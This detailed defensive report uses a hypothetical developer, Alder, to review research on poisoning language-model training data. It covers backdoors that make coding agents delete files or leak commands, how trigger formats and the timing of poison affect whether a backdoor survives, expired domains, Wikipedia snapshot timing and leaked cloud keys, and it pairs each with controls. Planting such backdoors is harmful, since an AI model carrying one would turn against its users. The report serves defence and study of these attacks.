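| Syros and colleagues, fine-tuning | 4 and 9 billion | 50% of the clean set, about 1,200 examples | Delete files, leak commands or let the attacker in | 84–95% on unfamiliar repositories |

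### Whether later training removes the poison

Developers train a model on a great deal of clean data after pretraining, which might remove a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues left this question mostly open. They gave a partly trained model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training it on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tested only three cases and drew no general rule. They did no fine-tuning or safety training on the models they had backdoored to produce gibberish.

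The best-known evidence that backdoors persist comes from Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiments. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts that Anthropic tried a range of safety-training methods and none removed the hidden behaviour. But Anthropic's researchers implanted those backdoors after pretraining, so Alder can't infer from their result whether a backdoor created by a few poisoned web documents would survive the rest of training.

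Hu, Hu and colleagues tested that, at least for small models. Their file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, all with clean data. The punctuation trigger's success rate fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Success was low immediately after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, and rose after clean fine-tuning, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

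That pipeline had no midtraining phase, though, and the researchers say they don't know how poison would fare in one.

In *Kerkoporta*, reinforcement learning helped the attacker. The poisoned fine-tuning had made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have put users off. On SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the score to 40.9%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model's raw SWE-bench score didn't recover, but its backdoor's success rate stayed at about 84%. The reinforcement learning used only 100–200 tasks, far fewer than a large developer would use, so it is a weak test of whether heavier training could remove the backdoor.

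Clean training can weaken some backdoors, but Alder has no good reason to rely on it. Alder also couldn't count on repairing the model afterwards. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, even when defenders know that a backdoor exists, because the attempt may leave part of the backdoor behind or damage the model's normal performance.

### What an intruder could choose

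Most of these pretraining experiments simulate an outsider whose documents end up at random positions in the training data. An intruder in the storage system could choose the format, position and timing of the altered records. Researchers have tested the effect of format fairly well, position partly and timing hardly at all.

The format of poisoned records can greatly affect whether an attack works. Hu, Hu and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the same file-path backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate was 3.2% with sample conversations in which an assistant ran the malicious command, and 92.7% with ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule, such as a note accompanying a code change. Such documents would also be harder to filter out because they don't look like attack transcripts.

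Syros and colleagues found something similar in fine-tuning. Their poisoned examples included reasoning text that explicitly mentioned the trigger. When they removed that text, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Defenders could search for such text, since clean training examples rarely discuss triggers. But the search would be unreliable, because an attacker could use other wording and larger models may not need the text.

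An intruder can also read the developer's code before choosing a format. Hu, Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know how the finished agent's conversations would be laid out, and deliberately kept that layout out of the poison. Someone inside Alder's systems could look it up. Neither team measured how much knowing the layout would help.

The position of the altered records matters in the one-shard example. Models process records in groups called batches and update their weights after each batch. In their language-switching tests, Souly and colleagues made poisoned records 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch. When the share was higher, the attack needed more poisoned records in total, probably because the model needs several separate updates to learn the behaviour.

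If Alder's training program shuffles the whole corpus, 250 documents from one shard will spread out much as they did in the main experiment. If it reads one shard at a time, they will arrive close together. But if the attacker has scattered them within the shard, they will still make up only about 0.25% of the documents in that stretch, far below the lowest density in the tests. Crowding would therefore probably not protect Alder, although Souly and colleagues didn't test poison from a single shard.

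If shards are read in order, an intruder who chooses which shard to alter also controls when the model sees the poison. Poison in the first shard would be followed by the rest of pretraining, while poison in the last would be followed almost immediately by the next training phase. The last shard looks like the better choice for an attacker, because continued clean training weakened the language-switching backdoor. But that experiment used one simple behaviour and didn't compare early and late poison in a complete training run. Souly and colleagues did test putting all the poison at the start or end of fine-tuning. They limit their conclusion about absolute numbers to data in random order, so a defender can't assume that 250 poisoned documents would have the same effect when an intruder controls the order.

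### Setting a threshold for Alder

No single number fits every attack, so Alder plans with cautious figures of 250 records for the web corpus and 20 for the much smaller fine-tuning and preference sets. The figure of 20 comes from the code experiment that AISLE cites. A write path that can change 20 records won't necessarily let someone build a dangerous agent, but Alder can't show that the path is harmless.

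Alder's storage administrator had planned an alert for any night on which more than 0.1% of the web corpus changed unexpectedly. In a corpus of a billion documents, an attacker could alter a million in one night without triggering it. The administrator therefore first replaces the alert with a rule that reports any change to a finished shard, since nobody should be editing those.

Alder then returns to the labelling company, which it had recorded as a single write path, and asks how many answers one worker can write or edit. The company says its busiest worker wrote 1,100. If that worker were dishonest, or someone stole their password, the attacker could alter far more than the threshold of 20 answers and nearly as many as the 1,200 examples in the strongest *Kerkoporta* condition. Alder asks the company to divide the work among more people and to have a second person review a sample from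 each worker. Keeping every worker below 20 would require hiring 2,000 people, but dividing the work still reduces the number of answers one person can alter.

Customer feedback is harder to judge. A customer can approve 20 answers in an afternoon, but the model wrote those answers, so the customer has less control over their content than a paid labeller does. Alder limits how many answers from one account can enter each monthly export. Someone could get around the limit by opening more accounts, so Alder also keeps the feedback out of training until an employee has read it.

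Almost every write path in the inventory lets someone change more records than its threshold. Because that number does little to identify the urgent paths, Alder ranks them mainly by how easily an attacker could gain access and whether anyone would notice the change. The tokenized shards rank near the top because of the passwords in notebooks and the missing hashes.

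## Downloading data from web addresses and public snapshots

Attackers can alter some public datasets without breaking into any system, because some of the data is downloaded from web domains that anyone can buy. Alder is considering adding two public sources to its web corpus: a list of two million addresses of engineering documents, and the English Wikipedia.

An index dataset is a list of web addresses whose content each user must download. Publishers choose this form because storing the content is expensive and sharing it may break copyright or privacy law. LAION-5B, for example, listed five billion images with their captions, and the images would have filled several hundred terabytes. Wikipedia publishes snapshots instead, so everyone who downloads the same snapshot gets the same text.

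Carlini and colleagues devised one attack on lists of web addresses and another on public snapshots. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at a listed address after the publisher has compiled the list, so users download something the publisher never saw. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot copies it. The bad text stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later.

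The two attacks need different defences. Hashes can reveal split-view poisoning but not frontrunning, because the snapshot never contained a good version.

### Buying a domain that a dataset lists

If the holder of a domain name stops paying the renewal fee, someone else can register the name and control what every address under it returns. Suppose a boiler manufacturer closed in 2024 and Alder's list still includes 400 of its manuals. Whoever buys the domain could serve altered versions of all 400 to anyone who later downloads the files on the list. Someone else can take over an abandoned cloud storage bucket in much the same way.

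Other systems that check a domain's ownership only once have the same weakness. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) examines Maven Central, a repository of Java software where developers prove they own a domain in order to publish under its name. The domains for 15% of those names had since expired or changed owners. A system for naming cryptocurrency wallets avoided the problem by checking the domain every time someone used the name.

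In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten index datasets. They counted a domain as expired only if every lookup from two data centres, in both May and August, failed to find it. They later added three datasets from 2023. The table gives their measurements and the hashes each publisher offered by the time Carlini and colleagues revised the paper.

| Dataset | Released | Data on expired domains | Minimum share for sale for $1,000 | Hashes of the content |
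|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes, but most download scripts ignore them |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes, but most download scripts ignore them |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | None |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the warning, as an option |
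| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Only a looser kind that attackers can fool |
| LAION-5B, in three parts | 2022 | 0.29–0.55% | 0.01–0.02% | Added after the warning |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09–0.24% | 0.01–0.02% | None |

An attacker with $1,000 can't buy control of all the data on expired domains, because registrars don't offer every expired name and the money doesn't cover all the names they do offer. But an attacker may need only a small share of a dataset. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

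Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new datasets can have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

Domains have continued to disappear. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports on a download of DataComp, another large list of images. By April 2026 the researchers had tried 372 million addresses and retrieved 76.1% of them. Another 2.9%, or about 11 million, failed because the domain name was unknown. That figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because a lookup can fail temporarily and an unknown domain isn't always for sale.

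A purchased domain affects only people who download the dataset after the purchase. To find out whether people were still downloading the original ten datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's files on those six domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned a "not found" error each time, so no one received altered data.

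The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed. In CC3M they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator and returned an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but that result was less certain because nobody had kept the original files, about 183 million images had changed, and the team could inspect only a few thousand of the domains involved. In 2026, Reese and colleagues still described the poisoning of web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

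### What the replaced images did to a model

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether this limited control was enough to change a model. The buyer of a domain can replace an image but not its caption, so they looked for captions that already suited the attack. To make a model mistake an unrelated picture for an apple, they found 1,000 images that were hosted on domains for sale and had the word "apple" in their captions. They replaced all of these images with that picture in their own copy of LAION-400M, then used the copy to train a model that matches images with text.

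They tried this with ten labels, and it worked for 60% of them. In a second test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter treat ten harmless pictures as pornographic, which worked at least 90% of the time. Each picture replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each test cost less than $1,000 in total. The researchers planted all 20 pictures in a single training run, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

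These success rates apply to models that match images with captions, and there is no reason to expect the same rates for language models. The experiments by Souly and colleagues are a better guide for text.

The same method of gaining access works for text, and it gives the attacker more control. In a text index, the page at each address is itself the training data, so whoever buys the domain can write everything on that page. The altered page must still pass the user's own filters, but the attacker doesn't depend on a crawler finding it, because every user downloads pages from the addresses in the index.

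Most large text datasets avoid this problem because they contain the text itself, but copyright law may change that. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) collected 122 million documents, or 314 billion tokens, from German university websites. It released only the addresses, descriptions and text hashes, because it is unsettled whether European law allows redistributing the text. Its crawls started from about 150 domains of institutions that award doctorates, and these institutions are unlikely to let their domains expire. Alder's list of engineering documents is riskier because it includes many small firms.

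### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site in bulk, so developers use its snapshots. In 2022, snapshots of the English edition started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each took nearly a day. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an article copied nine hours into one snapshot would be copied about nine hours into the next.

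Carlini and colleagues used past snapshots to predict when a program would copy a given article. By a conservative estimate, their predictions were accurate to within an hour on average. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but about 32% of the removals in the team's data took longer than an hour.

A timed edit fails if the program has already copied the article, or if a volunteer removes the edit before the program copies it. The team estimated the success rate from 18 months of past edits, without making any of their own. For each article, they calculated the chance that the edit would still be there when the program copied it, and set this to zero if the edit might have come too late. They averaged the results over all articles. When they were unsure of the copying time, they assumed whatever was worse for the attacker. With the best timing, 6.5% of edits would have reached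 the snapshot.

The 6.5% figure is the success rate for malicious edits, not the share of Wikipedia that one person could have rewritten. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 bad articles into a snapshot, and Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. But a false claim about a narrow subject might need only a few articles, and an attacker could try again whenever a volunteer removed the edit.

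Of the 35 Wikipedia language editions the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate for any edition was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a given article will be copied. Multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because less other text exists in many languages.

Wikipedia may be a tiny part of an English model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, compared with 97% for Common Crawl. But if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, a small source can still contain enough to poison a model.

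### Checking hashes and losing data

Publishers can prevent split-view poisoning by listing the SHA-256 hash of each file beside its address. The download program then discards any file that doesn't match. However, any edit changes the hash, so the program also discards files with harmless changes.

Carlini and colleagues measured how many images a strict hash check would reject from CC3M, for which they had the original images from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hashes. A strict check would therefore have rejected 1.8 million images, 62% of those still available, to exclude a few that might be malicious.

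Text can be much harder to recover. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to download a sample of their own index. They retrieved 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs, but recovered the exact original text for only 5% of the web pages and 8% of the PDFs. Availability fell with age, from 75% of the web pages in the June 2025 crawl to 19% of those in the February 2013 crawl.

Those hashes cover the extracted text instead of the downloaded file, so many unchanged PDFs failed the check. About 23% of the PDFs were identical to the archived files, nearly three times the share that passed the text check. The program that extracts text from PDFs often produced different text from an unchanged file. If publishers recorded a hash of the original PDF, users could keep far more documents and still detect any change to the file.

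Looser checks keep more data but protect less. COYO-700M, for example, comes with perceptual hashes, which stay roughly the same when someone resizes a picture. But an attacker can alter a malicious picture until its hash passes the check. For text, a looser check would accept pages that are mostly unchanged. That wouldn't protect Alder, because an attacker could change the pressure listed as safe for a boiler by editing one number in a long manual.

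Another option is to check the domain instead of the content. Web developers face a similar problem with scripts their pages load from other sites. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites a study in which only 3% of script addresses always returned the same content, so exact hashes were useless for the rest. The paper proposes that site owners write rules about what should stay the same, such as the network a script comes from.

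Alder could apply this idea by skipping any address whose domain was re-registered after the list came out. This would block most buyers of expired domains while accepting harmless edits by the original owners. It would also reject some honest sites. Carlini and colleagues found two domains in CC3M that looked newly purchased but had only lapsed and returned to the same owners. The rule wouldn't detect someone who hacked a site without buying its domain, whereas a hash would.

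### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the publishers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. The check is optional, so Alder would have to turn it on.

Published hashes help only if download programs check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. Hashes that a publisher adds late also can't reveal earlier changes. Nobody kept LAION-400M's original files, so its hashes probably come from a later download, and any image replaced before then would pass the check. Signed manifests guard against an attacker who takes over the publisher's account and replaces both the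 addresses and the hashes.

Some datasets are still plain lists of addresses. The three 2023 datasets in the table had no hashes, even though they came out after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings. The original LAION-5B is no longer available. The 2025 paper *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models* used its filtered replacement, which it describes as another set of image addresses, many of which no longer work.

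*Theia* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild Incidents1M, which also consists of labels and image addresses. The download program rejected incomplete files and error pages served as images, and replaced each dead address with another from the list. These checks ensure that every file is a valid image, but an image substituted by an attacker could also be valid and pass them.

Academic reviewers of the paper by Carlini and colleagues objected that the split-view attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing, and so exposed no new weakness. The researchers replied that those checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. These points can both be true, because publishers may have had reason to avoid a well-known fix. For CC3M, a strict check would have left users with a third of the original dataset. The researchers say LAION-400M made its hashes optional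 because many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

The list of engineering documents has no hashes, so Alder asks the publisher for the original files. The publisher can legally share only 600,000 of the two million documents, so Alder uses those and discards the rest. Losing 1.4 million documents matters little in a corpus of a billion. A developer that depended on the list for most of its data would find it harder to discard so many, and might instead use the domain check and have people read a sample of the changed pages.

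### Giving volunteers time to remove bad edits

A snapshot can exclude more vandalism if its publisher makes the copying time hard to predict or waits for volunteers to correct the text. Carlini and colleagues estimated the effect of each approach on the English Wikipedia.

To make the timing unpredictable, the copying programs would copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers needed 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, and an edit that lasts that long has about a 2.5/24, or 10%, chance of being copied. Random order would therefore protect about 90% of articles. This calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit after a volunteer removes it.

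Wikipedia could make its snapshot, wait, and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. Volunteers had removed 50% of vandalism after five minutes and 90% after a day, so waiting a day would leave 10% of it in the snapshot. Wikipedia should apply only trusted editors' corrections, because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good text.

A delay is the better choice for most users because it removes bad edits whether or not anyone timed them. Both estimates rely on averages, though. Half of vandalism disappeared within five minutes, but the average was 2.5 hours, so some edits must have lasted far longer. For example, an article about a discontinued boiler may have few readers who would notice a wrong number. Neither defence works against an edit so subtle that no volunteer ever corrects it.

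Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In January 2026, it ended the mid-month snapshot run and began publishing a new set of monthly exports alongside the old ones (Wikimedia, 2026). The new system draws on a table of current pages that Wikimedia updates daily, so the 2022 predictions about when a program would reach each article don't apply to the new exports.

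The 6.5% estimate is still relevant because pages-articles, one of the most useful files, is still on the old system. It contains the current text of the articles, and Wikimedia has no plan to move it. Monthly publication gives an attacker fewer chances each year but doesn't hide the timing. The new system has a job that looks for errors, but Wikimedia's design notes describe it as a search for missing or mismatched revisions, so a malicious edit that the system had copied correctly would pass.

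Wikimedia also publishes checksums for its snapshot files, which show whether a download is complete and unchanged. However, the checksum lists can be faulty. In September 2025, a user told Wikimedia that one list for the English edition was 476 bytes long, compared with 124 kilobytes the month before. Alder's download script therefore stops if a checksum is missing, instead of skipping the check.

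Alder can create its own delay without help from Wikimedia. It needs only about 3,000 articles on heating, plumbing and electrical safety. It downloads the monthly snapshot, waits two weeks, and then fetches the latest version of each article through a Wikimedia Enterprise service that allows 50,000 free requests a month. If the two versions match, Alder uses the article. If they differ, an employee reads the changes and decides which version to keep, because an attacker could have vandalised either one.

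### Common Crawl has no editors to wait for

Common Crawl publishes the pages themselves, so a domain that changes hands after a crawl can't alter that release. But a delay wouldn't protect it the way it can protect Wikipedia, because most websites have no volunteers who check every edit. Carlini and colleagues point out that developers also have no trusted original to compare a page with, and that a legitimate page might change by any amount between visits. They suggest that developers could trust a claim only if it appears on many sites, but leave the details to future work.

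An attacker may not need to control a site, because public comments let strangers add text to pages they don't own. Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a local copy, they replaced real comments with their own text and ran the pages through cleaning similar to that used for Dolma 3. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimated 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page would put the text into the training data.

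At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents. Trying only pages with comments would take far fewer attempts, since about 4% of them would succeed. The estimate assumes that the attacker can post in every comment section, so logins and moderators would lower the success rate. The team ran the same analysis on automated advertisements and concluded that they wouldn't work, because the page saved by the crawler doesn't include the advertisement's text.

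Getting text into the data doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. The researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. The models' outputs came to favour that company, but after fine-tuning on clean data the two largest models kept less than 15% of the effect. Planting text this way is source poisoning, so Alder has to deal with it when cleaning the text.

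Alder's weekly crawl of 300 manufacturers' sites has the same weakness as an index dataset, because the crawler returns to the same addresses no matter how long ago they were chosen. Alder checks the registration dates of all 300 domains and finds one that belonged to a manufacturer that closed two years ago. A new owner registered it last spring, and the crawler has collected 1,900 pages from it since. The pages are advertisements for kitchens, but their number is well above Alder's threshold of 250. Alder deletes them, restores the manufacturer's manuals from an older dated copy, and adds a rule that stops the crawler whenever a domain's registration changes.

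## Controlling who can change stored datasets

Once Alder has downloaded and checked a file, it puts the file in cloud storage, where it may sit for weeks before a training run reads it. Vandals and domain buyers can no longer affect that copy, but anyone who can write to the storage can replace it.

Cloud storage holds each file as a named object in a container, which Amazon calls a bucket. Programs generally can't edit part of an object. They upload a complete new one under the same name, and later readers get the replacement. An intruder could therefore replace shard 412 with a single request. Cloud providers expose their storage services to the internet, so the request could come from anywhere, and the main barrier is the credential it must include.

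### Roles, keys and shared links

A role is a set of permissions that a program or an employee takes on using a credential that soon expires. An access key is a pair of strings, one of them secret, that works until someone cancels it. A shared link includes the permission in the web address, so anyone with the address can use it without an account. Alder's cleaning program uses a role, the contractor who left last year had a key, and the labelling company uploads its answers through a link.

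Access to stored data can cover one file or every bucket the company owns, and can allow reading, writing, deleting or all three. People tend to grant too many permissions because a job fails at once if it lacks one it needs, but extra permissions don't stop it from running normally.

Software suppliers have done the same in their default settings. *Shadow Roles*, from the cloud security company Aqua, examines roles that Amazon Web Services (AWS) created for its customers. One quick set-up option for SageMaker, the AWS machine-learning service, created a role that could read and write every bucket in the customer's account. The default roles for Glue and EMR, two AWS services for processing large datasets, also had full access to storage, as did the role that Ray, the program JoyAI's developers use for deduplication, creates on AWS. A notebook meant only for plotting test scores could overwrite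 the training data if it ran with such a role.

After Aqua reported the problem, AWS narrowed its default permissions and emailed customers to explain that they had to correct their existing roles themselves. Ray's developers hadn't replied when the researchers published. Alder, which also runs its deduplication on Ray, finds that its Ray role dates from the first week of the project and can write to all 14 of the company's buckets.

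### A download link that could overwrite the files

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers put a link on GitHub so that people could download their image-recognition models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data such as backups of two employees' computers. The link also gave full control instead of read-only access, so anyone who used it could have replaced a model. The model files used the pickle format, so a replacement could have run commands on the computer of anyone who loaded it.

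Some version of the link had been public for nearly three years when Wiz, a cloud security company, reported it on June 22, 2023. The first version was due to expire in October 2021, but Microsoft's researchers extended it to October 2051. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after the report, and Wiz published its findings that September.

Neither company reported that anyone had altered a file. Microsoft (2023) listed the private information that outsiders could have read and concluded that customers were not at risk. It didn't report comparing the stored models with earlier copies, the check that people who had already downloaded a model would have wanted.

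The link was hard to notice because Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps no record of such links, which the user's browser signs with the storage account's master key. An administrator who inspects the account sees that it is private. Azure can log each use of a link, but only if the customer turns on logging for that account and pays for it. To cancel one link, an administrator has to replace the master key, which also breaks every other link signed with it. Microsoft's scanner found this link on GitHub, but the company wrongly dismissed it as a false alarm.

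Microsoft says that the link feature had no security flaw and that users must handle links with care. Wiz argues that companies shouldn't use account-wide links for outside sharing at all. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* gives some support to Wiz's view. It reports another case at Microsoft, in which links with excessive permissions could have let attackers replace the downloads for PC Manager, a Windows utility. If Microsoft's own staff made this mistake more than once, a reminder to be careful probably won't protect Alder.

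Microsoft recommends links that cover a single file where possible, allow only the operation needed and expire within an hour. Wiz also recommends keeping public files in a separate storage account, so that a misconfigured link to them exposes nothing else. Alder cancels the labelling company's permanent link, and the company now requests a new one for each delivery. Each link works for an hour and only allows uploads to one folder. This is less convenient for the labelling company, and Alder has to write a small program to issue the links.

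### Working keys inside public datasets

Attackers can also find credentials in training data itself. Public datasets contain a lot of copied code, and programmers sometimes leave keys in their code. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. One AWS key was in code that someone had pasted into a chatbot. The exchange became part of a public collection of chatbot conversations, which other people copied about 18 times.

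Such a key opens whatever its owner used it for, which could be another company's storage but usually isn't the dataset that contains the key. The scan found several kinds of credentials relevant to stored data and the code that processes it.

| Credential | Number found | What the test established |
|---|---|---|
| AWS keys that could list storage buckets | 907 | The key could see the names of buckets; nobody tested whether it could write to them |
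| Hugging Face write tokens | 237 | The token had permission to change its owner's files on the hub |
| Hugging Face organisation-admin tokens | 70 | The token had administrator permissions in an organisation |
| GitHub tokens with full repository access | 223 | The token had permission to change code |

Ayrey says that the team changed nothing and looked only at information such as bucket sizes. A key that can list buckets may not have permission to write to any of them, so 907 is not a count of datasets that strangers could have altered. The Hugging Face tokens are stronger evidence because they have write permission, but the scan doesn't show how many of them can change a dataset that anyone uses for training.

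The post is dated June 1, 2026, but the finished text must be later because it mentions the Hugging Face intrusion, which the company disclosed on July 16. Truffle probably published the post in late July or at the start of August, since TLDR IT's newsletter *221K AI secrets exposed, EU’s $11.4B AI bet, Scale AI’s new CEO* (2026) listed it as new on August 3.

Truffle sells software that searches for leaked credentials, so it has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Its basic count is still fairly solid, because a credential either logs in or doesn't, but the totals depend on the method. Ayrey counted 3,343 AWS keys that passed an identity check. In August, Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* put the number in Hugging Face datasets at 8,482. The later figure may be higher because it includes keys that worked when the scanners first found them during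 the previous four years.

The August study gives better evidence about write access. It classified 17.9% of the Hugging Face keys as root keys, which have complete control of an AWS account. The holder of a working root key can normally write to the account's storage, so the danger is clear without testing a bucket. But most of the accounts probably hold little of value. The median bill for July 2026 was three cents among the accounts, from all the study's sources, whose spending the team could see.

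Old keys are common because nothing forces anyone to replace them. Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys on August 10 and found that 88% still worked. Among those whose creation date it could read, the median age was five years. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on thousands of the monitoring company's customers, shows that keys in general also go unreplaced. In 2026, 30% of AWS users with an active access key had one more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023.

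Deleting the file that contains a key isn't enough, because other people may already have copies. Truffle Security also tested the credentials in The Stack v3, a snapshot of public code assembled for training models, and its *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that the median working credential had been public for 784 days. Alder could withdraw the demonstration package that contains its storage key, but any copies would still work until the key was cancelled. Alder cancels that key and the former contractor's on the same afternoon, and a monthly reporting job stops working because an engineer had borrowed the contractor's key for it.

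### From a notebook to the storage behind a model

An intruder whose first credential grants little access can often use it to find one that grants more. Hawkins's team at IBM X-Force Red showed this in authorised attacks on clients. In one scenario, the team tricked an employee with a phishing message, reached a data scientist's computer and took the login for a cloud notebook. The notebook contained the password for MLflow, a tool that records training runs and keeps a registry, or catalogue, of the resulting models. With that password, the team could download the models.

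Hawkins also lists the minimum permissions that each attack on SageMaker required. Copying a model required read access to the model registry and to storage, while replacing one required write access to storage but only read access to the registry. The registry entry points to a file in a bucket, so someone who replaces the file changes the model without editing the entry. Limiting registry approval to two people therefore does little to protect a model if 40 people can write to the bucket.

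A dataset catalogue has the same weakness. Alder marks datasets as "approved for training" on an internal web page that only the data team can edit, but the page links to a folder that the Ray role can write to.

Hawkins describes what worked against particular clients but doesn't say how many clients there were or how often the attempts failed, so Alder can't estimate from his account how likely such an attack is. However, a real attacker followed a similar route in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, collecting cloud credentials on a data-processing machine and using them to reach several internal clusters.

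### Buckets that someone else can register

Alder deletes old buckets to save money, which can create a new write path. By default, every S3 bucket name must be unique among nearly all AWS customers. When the owner deletes a bucket, its name becomes free, and whoever registers it next receives the requests meant for the old bucket, just as the buyer of an expired domain receives its traffic.

The security company watchTowr tested how much traffic abandoned buckets still receive. Starting in November 2024, it searched software, documentation and websites for references to deleted S3 buckets, and registered about 150 of those buckets itself. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* reports a total cost of a little over $400, including logging. In two months the buckets received more than eight million requests, some from government, military and bank networks. The requests were for software updates,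 complete virtual machines and other files that the requesting computers might have run.

watchTowr sent back nothing harmful, and AWS later took over the buckets so that nobody could misuse them. The eight million requests don't represent eight million potential victims, since one computer looking for updates may ask every few minutes. The team also reported no requests for training data. But a script that downloads a dataset from a deleted bucket would fail in the same way.

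Schneier (2025), in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, pointed out that the original owner can no longer send users a correction automatically, because it would have to come from the bucket the owner has lost.

AWS has since offered a partial fix. When creating a bucket, customers can now opt for a name that includes their account number, which no other customer can register (AWS, *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). Anyone can still register the name of a deleted bucket that used the older, shared system (AWS, *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*). Alder therefore uses the new names for new buckets and keeps its old buckets empty instead of deleting them. Its download scripts also specify which account should own each bucket, so a request fails if the owner has changed.

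### What each control prevents and costs

The easiest improvement is to separate read and write permissions. Training machines only need to read shards. The cleaning program needs to read raw pages and write cleaned text, but it doesn't need to change the raw pages. Narrow roles take time to set up, and jobs break when someone forgets to grant a permission. Alder loses two nights of processing after it narrows the Ray role, because the program had been saving temporary files in an unrelated bucket.

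Short-lived credentials make leaks less harmful. A program proves its identity to the cloud provider and receives a credential that expires, so a copy found in a dataset two years later no longer works. Among Datadog's customers that use GitHub's automation service, 54% of those on AWS rely only on this method for their automated jobs, compared with 22% on Google Cloud and 5% on Azure. An intruder who controls the machine can still use the current credential and request another when it expires. Datadog notes that the Shai-Hulud family of malware already searches infected machines for short-lived credentials.

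A company can also refuse requests that come from outside its own accounts or networks, even if the credential is valid. This blocks a thief who tries a stolen key from home. Datadog found such limits at 55% of organisations on AWS, up from 40% a year earlier. The limits can also disrupt legitimate work, so Alder has to add an exception for an engineer who processes data at a university.

Versioning keeps the old object when someone uploads a new one under the same name. Write-once storage also prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a version before a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two settings. In governance mode, administrators with a special permission can remove the lock. In compliance mode, nobody, including the holder of the root key, can remove the lock or shorten its term. The only way to delete the data early is to close the AWS account.

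The lock protects only a specific version of a file. Suppose Alder locks shard 412 for a year and an intruder then uploads a poisoned file with the same name. AWS accepts the upload as a new version. The good version remains, but a training program that requests "shard 412" gets the newest one. Alder's training program must therefore request the version identifier that Alder recorded when it approved the shard. Without that step, write-once storage helps Alder recover from poisoning but doesn't prevent it.

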